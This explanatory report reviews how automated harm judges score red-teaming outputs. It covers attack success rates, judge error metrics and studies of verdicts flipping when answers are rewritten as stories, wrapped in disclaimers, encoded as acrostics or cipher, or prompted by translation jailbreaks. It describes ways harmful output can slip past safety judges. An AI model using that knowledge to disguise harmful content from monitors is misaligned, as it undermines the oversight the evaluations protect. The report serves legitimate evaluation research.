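# Can automated harm judges reliably score figurative, stylized or encoded model outputs?

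## What is a harm judge, and how is it normally checked?

A large language model is a program that writes answers to requests in ordinary language, and its developers usually train it to refuse requests for dangerous or abusive material. Researchers test that training by *red teaming*, which means sending the model harmful requests, often in disguise, and counting how often it complies. A disguise that gets the model to comply is called a *jailbreak*.

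A single experiment can yield thousands of answers, so people seldom read them all. Instead, a second automated system, the harm judge, labels most of them safe or unsafe. It receives each answer from the model under test (the target model), usually along with the request. The share of answers labeled unsafe is the attack success rate (ASR). Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported an ASR, but only 13 used human annotation to evaluate harm.

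Developers built most of these judges for answers that state their content openly. Models can also answer in verse, allegory, program code or cipher, and a judge that labels harm accurately in a numbered list may not do so in these forms.

### From request to success rate

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, set out the pipeline that much later work follows. A test item starts as a *behaviour*, a plain description of something a public model should not do, such as writing a sexist email about a colleague. An attack method turns the behaviour into one or more test cases, which are the messages the target model actually receives. The target model answers each one, up to a fixed length. The judge then compares the answer with the behaviour and returns 1 (the attack worked) or 0. For a behaviour $y$, an attack method $g$ that produces test cases $x_1,\dots,x_N$, a target model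 $f$ that writes $T$ tokens (word fragments) and a judge $c$,

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big).$$

If a judge labels three of ten answers unsafe, the ASR is 30%. Nearly everything open to dispute in this calculation depends on the judge, $c$. The output length, $T$, also matters. With a simple phrase-matching judge, Mazeika and colleagues could change the ASR by up to 30% by changing only how much the target model wrote.

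Some papers count requests instead of answers. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) samples several answers per request and counts the request as a failure if any of them meets the criterion. For example, if 20 requests get ten answers each, and five of the requests get one unsafe answer each, the ASR is 2.5% by answer but 25% by request.

### The kinds of judge

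The oldest kind of harm judge looks for refusal phrases. The list that Wan and colleagues tested has 37 entries, including "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "never" and "is not". The judge labels an answer safe if it contains any of them and unsafe otherwise, so a harmful ballad with "never" in its refrain would be labeled safe. Such judges also mislabel harmless text. When Mazeika and colleagues tested one on random benign paragraphs, it labeled only 28.2% of them correctly. Even so, 14 of the 76 papers in the review used phrase matching, sometimes alongside other methods.

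Trained classifiers are the most common kind, used in 39 papers. Many are guard models, which companies build to moderate live conversations and researchers borrow for scoring. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known one, from Meta. Its input is a numbered list of prohibited categories with descriptions, the conversation, an instruction to assess either the user's message or the model's, and the required output format. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the category. Meta's in-house red team labelled 13,997 requests and answers, and Meta trained the classifier on three quarters of them. Because the categories are part of the input, a user can change them without retraining the classifier.

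WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, separately judges whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between the last two with a user who asks how to "kill" a Python process (a running program). A helpful answer and a needless refusal are both harmless, so a harm label cannot distinguish them.

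The HarmBench classifier has the narrower job of deciding whether a given answer carries out a specific behaviour. Its developers had GPT-4 label large batches of answers, collected the cases where their smaller model gave a different label, retrained it on those cases and repeated the cycle 15 times. Much of the classifier's standard for harm therefore comes from GPT-4 and the written rules in GPT-4's prompt.

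The remaining kind is an ordinary chat model with a *rubric*, the written criteria for what counts as unsafe. In the review, 35 papers used this kind of judge. Some rubrics are a single line asking for a harm rating from 1 to 5. More careful ones split the decision. *Style Over Substance* (2026) has the judge answer one question about refusal and another about whether the response contains operationally useful content, with an instruction to ignore tone. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama-3-8B often refused to act as a judge at all, and used the 70-billion-parameter version instead.

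StrongREJECT is a widely used rubric of this kind. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, introduced it after finding that earlier automated judges greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked. The judge records whether the answer is a refusal (0 or 1) and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives the formula, in which both ratings are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

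$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refusal})\times\frac{\text{specificity}+\text{convincingness}}{2}.$$

The version of the rubric in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tells the judge to give the higher rating when in doubt.

Converting scores into an ASR requires a cutoff, and papers choose different ones. For example, an answer that does not refuse, with specificity 3 and convincingness 2, scores 0.375. That is a failure under the main criterion of *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, which counts any score above zero, but safe under the 0.5 threshold that Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) applied to a fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Wan and colleagues, who rated harm from 1 to 5, got an ASR of 4.6% with a cutoff of 3 and 1.3% from the same ratings when only a 5 counted.

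### Measuring a judge's mistakes

Researchers check a judge by having people label a sample of answers and comparing those labels with the judge's. The table below uses invented data for 200 answers, 40 of which people labeled harmful.

| | People: harmful | People: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 30 | 8 | 38 |
| Judge: safe | 10 | 152 | 162 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful answers that the judge labels safe (10 of 40, or 25%). Some papers instead report recall, which is 100% minus the FNR. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that the judge labels unsafe (8 of 160, or 5%). Precision, calculated from the top row, is the share of the judge's unsafe labels that people agree with (30 of 38, or 79%). Accuracy, which many papers call agreement, is the share of all answers that the judge and people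 label the same way (182 of 200, or 91%).

Accuracy looks good here even though the judge misses a quarter of the harm. A judge that called everything safe would still reach 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.91. The judge labels 19% of outputs "unsafe" and people label 20% "harmful", so chance agreement is $p_e=0.19\times0.20+0.81\times0.80=0.686$. Kappa is therefore 0.71, compared with 0 for the judge that labels everything safe.

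Real checks also show that a judge can have high overall accuracy and still miss many harmful answers. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI's moderation tool made 80 errors on 1,040 answers (about 92% accuracy). Only 48 of those answers were harmful by the human label, and the tool missed 35 of them. Its kappa was 0.21, and calling every answer safe would have been more accurate. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which tested current models such as Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reports 89.0% agreement between people and a panel of three automated evaluators on 600 answers. The panel's false positive rate was 2.3% and its false negative rate was 23.6%.

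Kappa is also almost uninformative when nearly every answer belongs to one class, because the true labels vary so little. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) had two people label 80 answers that were, by construction, almost certainly all harmful, and therefore reported their raw agreement instead of kappa.

Precision also depends on how common harm is in the sample. If the invented judge keeps the same FNR and FPR but only 20 of 400 answers are harmful, it catches 15 of them and raises 19 false alarms, so its precision falls from 79% to 44%. Precision measured on a sample with a lot of harm therefore does not carry over to a model that rarely produces harmful answers.

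Readers also have to check what error rates are divided by. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7% on 270 answers, but it divides both the 26 misses and the 10 false alarms by all 270. The reported precision of 94.4% implies that people found roughly 195 of the answers harmful and 75 harmless. Dividing the misses by the harmful answers and the false alarms by the harmless ones, as is standard, gives about 13% for both rates.

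### The standard human-labelled sets

Much of the evidence that judges work comes from two collections. For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues ran their baseline attacks on many target models and picked about 600 of the answers, using their own classifier's verdicts to choose positive and negative cases. Gao used 596 of these answers, each labelled by three people, and treated the majority label as correct. The HarmBench classifier matched that label on 93.2% of the answers, a GPT-4 judge on 88.4%, refusal matching on 69.9% and an early Llama Guard on 66.9%.

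The other collection comes from JailbreakBench. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 200 jailbreak prompts with their answers. The experts agreed about 95% of the time, and the majority vote settled the rest. The team then added 100 benign items from XS-Test, a set of innocent questions that look like harmful ones. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, count 110 unsafe and 190 safe answers in the result. The six judges that Chao and colleagues compared did very differently on it:

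| Judge | Agreement | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4 with a rubric | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3-70B with a rubric | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

The HarmBench classifier drops from 93.2% on its own benchmark to 78.3% here, mostly because it flags many of the XS-Test items. A different mix of ordinary answers was enough to cause this drop, without any poetry.

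People do not always agree with each other either. Three annotators reached a Fleiss kappa (the version of kappa for more than two raters) of only 0.50 on whether the answers in WildGuard's test set of 1,725 request-and-answer pairs were harmful. WildGuard's own F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 81.5 on answers to direct requests and 68.4 on answers to adversarial ones.

Many papers run their own small check of the judge. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama Guard 3 matched the human consensus on 94.8% of 97 answers, with a kappa of 0.90, and all five errors were false alarms. This is decent evidence that the judge is accurate on answers like those in the sample, but little evidence of its accuracy on other kinds.

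Both standard sets consist mostly of plain prose because of how they were collected. HarmBench's text attacks append optimized strings to a request, wrap it in a role-play template or argue with the target model. None is designed to elicit verse or cipher, and several specifically target an affirmative opening, which tends to lead into ordinary instructions. The labelling rules also favour plain prose, since a harmful answer cannot be vague and must be in English or easy for an English speaker to recognize. Some behaviours do ask for emails or articles, and one template for the classifier's training data asked for a creative or unusual treatment. But the published agreement figures are broken down by whether a behaviour has added context, not by the style of the answer. When Eiras and colleagues wanted JailbreakBench answers in the form of news reports and stories, they had to use another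 model to rewrite them, and the rewriting changed some judges' verdicts.

### Styled requests, styled answers and encoded answers

Papers on unusual language often group together situations that require different things of a judge. For example, a bread recipe can stand in for the forbidden content.

Suppose a user asks for the recipe in rhyme, and the model replies with a numbered list of ingredients and steps. Only the request is styled, so the judge scores the kind of answer it was built for, and the open question is mainly whether the target model refuses. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) studies changes to the request by paraphrasing and translating it. Its results are far more relevant to the target model's refusals than to judges, although a translated request may also produce an answer in another language for the judge to score.

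Suppose the model replies with a story about a ship's cook who measures the flour, kneads the dough and lights the oven. This answer is *stylized*, because the content is literal and only the form is a story. If the flour and water become two lovers and the oven becomes a long summer, the answer is *figurative*, because a reader has to interpret it to find a recipe. The judge must look past the form in both cases, but a reader could reasonably doubt that the figurative answer contains a recipe at all.

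An *encoded* answer uses a rule to hide its content. The first letters of a poem's lines might spell out the ingredients, or a cipher might replace every letter. Readers who know the rule can recover the exact text with little interpretation, but without it the answer looks like an innocent poem or gibberish. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language benchmark, all seven judges caught fewer unsafe answers when those answers were written as acrostics.

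A high ASR for "poetic" attacks can therefore rest on perfectly plain answers, and then it gives no evidence about how judges handle poems.

### Which request the judge reads

In the ASR formula, the judge receives the behaviour $y$ but not the disguised message $x_i$. Papers differ on which of these they give the judge. Among the earlier evaluations that Mazeika and colleagues list, some gave it the plain behaviour, some gave it only the attack message, and one gave it both. *Style Over Substance* and *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* supply the original harmful intent. The judge prompt in *DoubtProbe* (2026) allows for a "harmful or adversarially wrapped request".

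In the bread recipe example, the disguised request might ask for a sea shanty about a baker. A judge that reads this request would treat the output as the shanty requested, whereas one that reads the plain request would check the verses for a recipe. *Who Judges the Judges?* describes a similar real case. The guard model YuFeng-XGuard appears to have treated a request as harmless translation work and missed the harmful claim in the translated text, while another judge, MD-Judge, assessed the meaning of the output and classified it correctly.

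Some judges score the answer without the request. Wan and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool this way, and it flagged 34 answers from one target model that the human label counted as failed attacks. The phrase list classed 32 of those as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. In the same study, the HarmBench classifier read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer, so it could miss the substance of a long story.

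Giving the judge the plain request may also prime it to find harm in an answer that has none. HarmBench tested for simple cases of this error with random benign paragraphs and with harmful answers to unrelated behaviours. Its classifier got 98.0% of the first group and 93.4% of the second right. The tests did not cover the harder case of a suggestive poem with no harmful content, judged alongside an explicit request.

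The people who provide the reference labels can also be shown either the original request or only the disguised version. The annotators in the study by Schwinn and colleagues saw the original. If a judge sees only the disguised version, part of its disagreement with such annotators comes from missing information, and a better judge model would not necessarily remove it.

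## What counts as harm when the answer is a poem, a story or a cipher text?

A judge and a human annotator can both understand a request and its answer but label the answer differently because they apply different definitions of harm. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish the success criterion, the standard an expert would use to decide whether an answer is a failure, from the judge, which only stands in for that standard. They argue that nobody can meaningfully discuss a judge's accuracy until the criterion is defined. The definition also has to be sensible. They give the example of calling an answer unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus", which is precise but useless.

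The choice of definition matters much more for verse, fiction and cipher text than for a detailed list of dangerous instructions, which is unsafe under nearly any definition.

### Four definitions of harm

The first definition is *willingness to comply*. The judge prompt in *JailbreakRadar* (2024) accepts any relevant content, direct or indirect, including a bare expression of willingness, even if the answer breaks off. HarmBench's rules are partly similar. An answer counts if it is a clear attempt to do what the request describes, and code with errors still qualifies, but answers that are vague, very short or merely discuss the behaviour do not. Mazeika and colleagues wrote these rules over several months, adding points when they found test answers that earlier versions did not cover.

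Measuring a model's willingness to comply makes sense for testing whether safety training held, but willingness indicates harm only if the requests are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier jailbreak study, which included a question about using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that complying with one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable.

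*Actionable content* is a narrower standard, under which an answer is unsafe if it contains something a person could act on. Versions differ in strictness. The annotators for *Aya Model* (2024) marked an answer harmful if it encouraged the harmful goal or proposed at least one applicable action, even an imperfectly accurate one. The rubric in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Xinran Zhang, 2026) counts an answer as harmful only if it gives specific, rather than general, information that enables the behaviour.

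*Real usefulness* is an even stricter standard. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* treats an answer as dangerous only if the model is both willing and able to help, so an incoherent answer scores zero, just like a refusal. JADES, a more recent judge, splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the answer addresses each.

The last definition is *sensitive appearance*, meaning explicit words and themes. Moderation tools often measure something close to this. Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that a response can contain toxic language without answering the request, and that a harmful answer can use only neutral words.

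Suppose that bread recipes are forbidden, a user asks for one, and the model replies:

> White dust and water quarrel, then embrace,
> and sleep beneath a cloth until they've grown.
> A little house of fire shuts its door,
> and what went in as cloud comes out as stone.

| Definition | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness | Unsafe | The model did not refuse, and it wrote about making bread. |
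| Actionable content | Depends on the version | The poem hints at mixing, resting and baking, but gives no quantities, times or temperatures. |
| Real usefulness | Probably safe | A novice could not bake from it. With specificity 1 and convincingness 3, its StrongREJECT score is 0.25. |
| Sensitive appearance | Safe | It never mentions flour, dough or bread. |

Under the *Aya Model* instructions, leaving the mixture under a cloth until it grows is arguably one applicable action, which is enough to label the poem "harmful". Under Zhang's rubric, the same line is general information. So an annotator who looks for willingness to help and a judge that scores usefulness will disagree about this poem, even if the judge gets better at reading poetry.

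The opposite problem is harder to spot, because a judge that misses the metaphor altogether will call the poem safe and so agree with an annotator who understood it and found it useless. Their agreement doesn't show whether the judge can understand verse.

Mu's comparison of six judges against the same human labels gives some idea of how much the choice of judging method matters on real answers. The five judges that needed a chat model all used the same one. On 330 answers that were not refusals, JADES matched the human label 95.2% of the time and JailbreakBench's judge 85.5%. Only 73 of those answers were successes, so a judge that rejected every answer would have matched 78% of the labels. More than a third of the answers that JailbreakBench's judge accepted were failures according to the annotators.

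JADES also came first on a second set of 400 answers. The JADES team had built that set, so the lead may partly reflect an idea of success that the judge and the set's labels share. Its annotators could also label an answer "partially successful", which might well fit the bread poem, and Mu counted those answers as successes.

### Three hard cases

The argument for counting the vague, metaphorical bread poem as a failure is that the model engaged with a request it should have refused. The user can ask for another verse or an explanation of the first, and someone who knows a little about baking will learn more from the poem than a novice will.

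The argument against counting the poem as harmful is that the reader supplies most of the recipe. Anyone who recognises dough in "white dust and water" probably knows how to make it already. HarmBench would exclude the poem as too vague. A judge that has seen the plain request might also fill in the missing steps and then score the poem as if it had included them.

In *h4rm3l* (2024), a study of automatically composed jailbreaks, a model told to create an event page for a fake protest only repeated the instruction. Annotators labelled the answer "unclear" because it was not a full refusal. *JailbreakRadar* requires an answer to add substance beyond the request, so it would count this one as a failed attack.

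This choice can decide the result of an experiment. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, using 50 requests on each of three models. Refusal matching counted 144 of the 150 cases as successes (96.0%), while a judge following StrongREJECT's instructions counted four (2.7%). The researchers read the 50 final answers from one of the models, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, apparently because the model took translation to be the task. Much of the gap on this attack plausibly comes from whether a judge counts any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, though the two judges may also have made ordinary mistakes.

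Repeating an instruction gives nobody anything new. An answer that repeats harmful material, such as a defamatory letter the user pasted into the request, is harder to dismiss. The user already had the letter, so a researcher measuring what attackers gain from the model should probably not count the answer as harmful unless the model improved the letter. A company that filters what its chatbot publishes has good reason to count it, because the copy is just as defamatory as the original and other people may read it.

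A faithful translation or encoding adds no facts, but a translation can put a dangerous procedure in front of people who could not read the original. *h4rm3l* counts harmful content as harmful whatever its shape or format. Yet translating a text does not mean endorsing it, and moderators, journalists and courts need accurate translations of vile material. In the case from *Who Judges the Judges?*, the guard model that passed a harmful claim as ordinary translation work may have been following a defensible policy that differed from the benchmark's.

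Encoding text that the user supplied raises the same questions. If the model composes new harmful content and delivers it in cipher, the argument for counting it as harm is much stronger, since whoever asked for the cipher presumably knows the key. But a well-encoded answer would fail HarmBench's rule that success must be easy for an English speaker to recognise. The rule makes sense for annotators, who have to verify what they label, but the user may be able to read an answer that an annotator can't. Decoding the answer before judging it avoids this problem and shows whether the model encoded the text correctly. If the decoded version is gibberish, the judge can count only the model's willingness to comply.

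### Do models follow the definition in their instructions?

A precise rubric would settle many of these cases if judges followed it. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested whether models do this, using three policies. Under the *appearance* policy, a text is unsafe if explicit or severe expressions dominate it. Under the *intention* policy, it is unsafe if the author endorses or encourages harmful behaviour. The *demonstration* policy covers practical guidance and details specific enough to imitate. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-7B labelled texts from four moderation datasets, applying one policy at a time.

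Existing datasets mix these criteria into a single label, so the researchers needed new reference labels. They had GPT-4.1 score each text from 0 to 10 on six properties, including sensitive vocabulary, the author's support for the act, and the presence of instructions, without showing it the policies. They then used fixed thresholds to convert the scores into labels. For a text to violate the intention policy, for example, its harmful theme and the author's support both had to score above 3, and support had to exceed the author's critical distance by more than 2.

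The most informative measure uses only texts that should get different labels under two policies, and counts how often a model labels a text correctly under both. Random guessing would score 25%. When the two policies were intention and demonstration, the scores on ToxicChat, a dataset of real conversations between users and chatbots, were 17% for GPT-5.2, 15% for Qwen, 7% for Gemini and 6% for Llama. Scores on the other three datasets ranged from 22% to 53%. All four models had at least 90% accuracy on ToxicChat's original, combined labels.

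One of the texts was a user's question about how to kill someone and escape punishment. It expresses violent intent but contains no guidance, and Llama marked it unsafe under both policies. Llama also labeled a harmless question about which piracy websites to avoid as containing practical guidance.

Under the appearance policy, the models' errors were mostly false alarms on the two datasets where the researchers broke down the errors. Under the intention policy, Gemini caught only 25% of the unsafe texts in Civil Comments, a collection of online comments. A judge that made both kinds of error would probably flag a harmless story for its ugly dialogue and pass a politely worded poem praising violence.

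People wrote most of the texts in these datasets, so the figures do not apply directly to model answers. The reference labels are also a weakness, particularly for fiction. A text violates the demonstration policy if it has a harmful theme and scores above 4 for vividness, even if it contains no steps, so a vivid battle scene could count as practical guidance.

The researchers checked the labels with five annotators on 200 texts, deliberately including many on which the policies conflict. Excluding texts without a clear majority for safe or unsafe, the annotators' majority label matched the derived label in 82% of cases for appearance, 84% for intention and 98% for demonstration. Bad labels are therefore unlikely to explain the whole failure. The main pattern also remained when the researchers raised most of the thresholds to 5.

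### One definition, twelve wordings

Zhang's April 2026 study of judge configuration varied the judge's instructions but kept the same rubric, which counts only specific, actionable information as harmful. Six models answered HarmBench's 400 text requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every answer under 12 prompts. The prompts had the judge assess each answer claim by claim or as a whole, with or without an expert role, and each of the four combinations had three wordings.

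The judge labeled between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful, depending on its prompt. Most of that range came from wording alone. Among the claim-by-claim prompts that gave the judge an expert role, a version describing "an expert in AI safety assessment" produced a rate of 13.3%, and one describing "a seasoned content safety specialist" produced 33.3%. Across all pairs of prompts, the judge's verdicts agreed with an average kappa of 0.62.

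Some results were more stable. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points, and DeepSeek V3 was the least safe of the six models under every prompt. But GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had similar rates, and their order changed with the prompt in 83.6% of the simulated samples that Zhang drew from the 400 requests.

The instability was also concentrated in copyright requests, such as those for song lyrics. Their harmful rate moved by 39.6 points between prompts, while no other category's rate moved by more than 5.4. Copyright makes up a quarter of the requests, so it contributes up to about 10 points of movement to the overall rate. All other categories together contribute less than 3.

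The criterion "specific, actionable information" fits song lyrics poorly and does not settle whether a close paraphrase counts. Mazeika and colleagues had avoided this problem by comparing the text with the original by computer instead of using a language model to judge copyright. They did so because an attempt to reproduce a work looks much like a new work inspired by it. Zhang's result is therefore best read as a warning about cases that the rubric leaves unclear. The bread poem is another such case, since the rubric leaves unclear whether a metaphor can be "specific". But Zhang did not single out verse or measure its effect.

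The study also has no human labels, so it cannot show which wording was right. Its tables are inconsistent in places. An appendix gives GLM-5's range as 6.4 points, while the main results give 18.6, although DeepSeek V3's range is similar in both (25.0 and 24.2).

### When people disagree with each other

Researchers usually ask people to decide which judge is right, but this works only as well as people agree. In the check by Zhang and colleagues, two annotators with the same guidelines chose the same label 70% of the time for appearance, 71% for intention and 83% for demonstration, counting "uncertain" against "safe" or "unsafe" as a disagreement. Agreement can be good for plain answers. The three annotators of Mu's 400-answer set reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

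Disagreement among people limits how well even an excellent judge can score. Suppose that 70 of 100 poems are clear cases and that competent annotators split evenly on the other 30. The majority label on those 30 depends on who was on the panel, so a judge that interprets every poem correctly will match only about 15 of them, for an expected agreement of 85%. A judge with 85% agreement might be as good as the labels allow, or it might be getting 15 clear cases wrong. The overall percentage doesn't show which is true, and majority labels don't show whether a vote was unanimous or two to one.

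Forcing a choice between two labels can also make raters appear to disagree when they hold the same view. Suppose an annotator and a judge both think the bread poem could reasonably go either way, but when in doubt the annotator tends to choose "safe" and the judge "unsafe". They will usually disagree on such poems. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* and prove that binary answers alone do not contain enough information to recover which labels raters found reasonable. Adding a "maybe" option, with instructions to use it whenever both labels are defensible, fixes this.

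The researchers illustrated the drawback of forced-choice ratings with toxicity data from Civil Comments, using five commercial models as candidate judges. The original annotation merged "not toxic" with "hard to say", so the researchers had to assume what share of those answers came from raters who also considered "toxic" reasonable. If the share was 30%, the standard method of choosing the judge with the highest agreement selected Claude Sonnet 3.5, which would make the same allow-or-block decision as people on 55% of comments. Mistral Small would have matched them on 84%. If the share was zero, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best choice. The ranking of the judges therefore depended on information that the forced-choice ratings did not record.

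### When a "disputed" label is better

A third label makes sense when competent people can apply the same written criterion to the same text and defend opposite verdicts, as with many vague metaphors. An annotator who cannot follow a poem needs a separate "cannot tell" option, because a better reader might settle the matter. "Partially successful" is also different, because people can fully agree that an answer gives half a recipe.

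Some guard models already have a third label. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes one that sorts text into safe, unsafe and "controversial", meaning that its harmfulness depends on context or may vary between applications. Users can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The better mode depends on the benchmark. When the largest version classified requests, its F1 score on ToxicChat was 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode, while on Aegis it was 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The model was the same, so a large part of what looks like error on either benchmark reflects a difference in how strictly the benchmarks' creators defined "unsafe".

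The Qwen team's "controversial" label may not capture the texts that people dispute. The team trained some models to lean towards "safe" and others towards "unsafe", and marked a text controversial when their predictions conflicted. This finds texts near a model's decision boundary, but if every model missed a poem's metaphor, they would all label the poem safe.

A "disputed" label also lets researchers show how much the attack success rate depends on the definition of harm. They can report the rate twice, counting disputed outputs first as safe and then as unsafe. If people label 20 of 200 poems unsafe and another 30 disputed, the two rates are 10% and 25%.

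The binary choice is still better when more work would settle the question. Annotators should decode a cipher before labelling it disputed, and if the rubric doesn't cover repeated requests, researchers should fix it first. Otherwise the third label becomes a catch-all for difficult cases. A live moderation system must eventually show or block each answer, so it needs a rule for disputed ones, but that rule can come after the labelling.

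## Do verdicts change when only the style of an answer changes?

Researchers test whether style affects a judge by taking an answer whose correct label they know, changing its wording or tone but not its content, and having the judge score both versions. The definition of harm also stays the same, so a good judge should give both versions the same verdict.

Researchers change the style in two ways. *Rewriting* uses another model to turn the whole answer into, say, a story. The result resembles a real stylized answer, but the rewriting model may add or lose content. *Wrapping* adds a fixed sentence or two, such as a disclaimer, before or after the unchanged answer. This preserves any harmful content, but the answer also keeps its original format, such as a numbered list.

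### Rewriting answers as lists, news and stories

Eiras and colleagues took 100 answers from the JailbreakBench set, half of which had been labelled harmful by a majority of human annotators. They instructed Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, to rewrite each answer as a bullet-point list, a formal news report and a story while keeping the meaning, information and keywords. A human annotator who hadn't seen the original labels then labelled the rewritten answers, and agreed with the original labels on 99% of the news reports and all of the lists and stories.

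Four judges scored every version. The table gives each judge's FNR, then its FPR.

| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% / 22% | 14% / 16% | 24% / 20% | 36% / 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% / 10% | 48% / 10% | 52% / 8% | 70% / 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% / 12% | 2% / 12% | 4% / 16% | 2% / 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% / 12% | 2% / 10% | 2% / 10% | 12% / 6% |

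With only 50 harmful answers, each miss adds two percentage points to a judge's false negative rate. The HarmBench classifier missed six of the original answers, 12 of the news report versions and 18 of the story versions. ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, missed 25 originals and 35 stories. WildGuard went from one miss to six, a rise of 10 points, although the paper's text gives 12. Llama Guard 3 barely changed, and bullet points made little difference to any judge's false negative rate.

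The three judges that missed more harm in stories also raised fewer false alarms, so the story form seems to have made them more likely to answer "safe" whatever the content. Much of this shift doesn't show in overall accuracy. WildGuard's accuracy fell only two points, from 93% to 91%, because three fewer false alarms offset most of the five extra misses.

The stories differed from the originals in more than tone. In the example that Eiras and colleagues published, a short list of methods becomes a brooding narrative with menacing imagery and an invented line of dialogue. The judge has to find the same harmful content in much more text, and the added length alone might affect its verdict. In a separate test on the plain answers, the HarmBench classifier's FNR rose from 12% to 94% when the researchers appended a refusal thousands of characters long, but this test doesn't separate the effect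 of length from that of refusal language.

### Flip rates, paired tests and the noise floor

Error rates before and after a change can hide verdicts that moved in opposite directions. *Style Over Substance*, the largest of the wrapping experiments on safe-or-unsafe verdicts from chat models, therefore tracks each answer individually. Its main measure is the *flip rate*, the share of a judge's correct verdicts that change when only the presentation changes. For harmful answers, this is

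$$P(\text{wrapped answer judged safe}\mid\text{answer harmful, original judged unsafe}).$$

Suppose a judge correctly flags 90 of 100 harmful answers. When a disclaimer is added to the start of each answer, the judge misses nine of those 90 but catches two of the ten it missed before. The flip rate is 10% (9 of 90), while the false negative rate (FNR) rises from 10% to 17%. Because the flip rate counts only new errors, even a judge that changed its verdicts at random would have a positive flip rate.

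The exact McNemar test uses only the verdicts that changed, here nine one way and two the other, to check whether the changes favour one direction. If the disclaimer had no consistent effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Eleven tosses split 9–2 or more unevenly about 6.5% of the time, so this result would narrowly miss the usual 5% standard. The study tested each judge on nine wrappers, and running more tests makes it more likely that one passes by luck. The study therefore also applies a Holm correction, which makes the standard stricter.

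The same reasoning gives a rough check on the storytelling results. The HarmBench classifier missed 12 more stories than originals. Even in the least convincing case, with 18 new misses and six new catches, a split that uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. WildGuard's five extra misses could be chance, since a split that uneven would happen at least 6% of the time. ShieldGemma's ten extra misses could be chance or a real effect, because the published rates do not show how many verdicts changed in each direction. These calculations do not correct for the 12 combinations of judge and style that Eiras and colleagues tested.

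A judge may also change its verdict when the answer stays the same, because commercial models can respond differently to identical input even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. *Style Over Substance* had most of its judges score each original answer three times, and defines the *noise floor* as the share of answers whose three verdicts were not all the same. This was 0.5% for GPT-4o-mini but 4.8% for DeepSeek-Chat. None of DeepSeek's flip rates exceeded 3.5%, so the experiment provides no evidence about its sensitivity to style.

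Newer models also change some verdicts for reasons unrelated to an answer's style. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, they changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts when the researchers repeated a question, added a meaningless string to the instructions or swapped the order of two arguments. The researchers chose items on which judges were likely to be uncertain, so the rates for ordinary answers may be lower.

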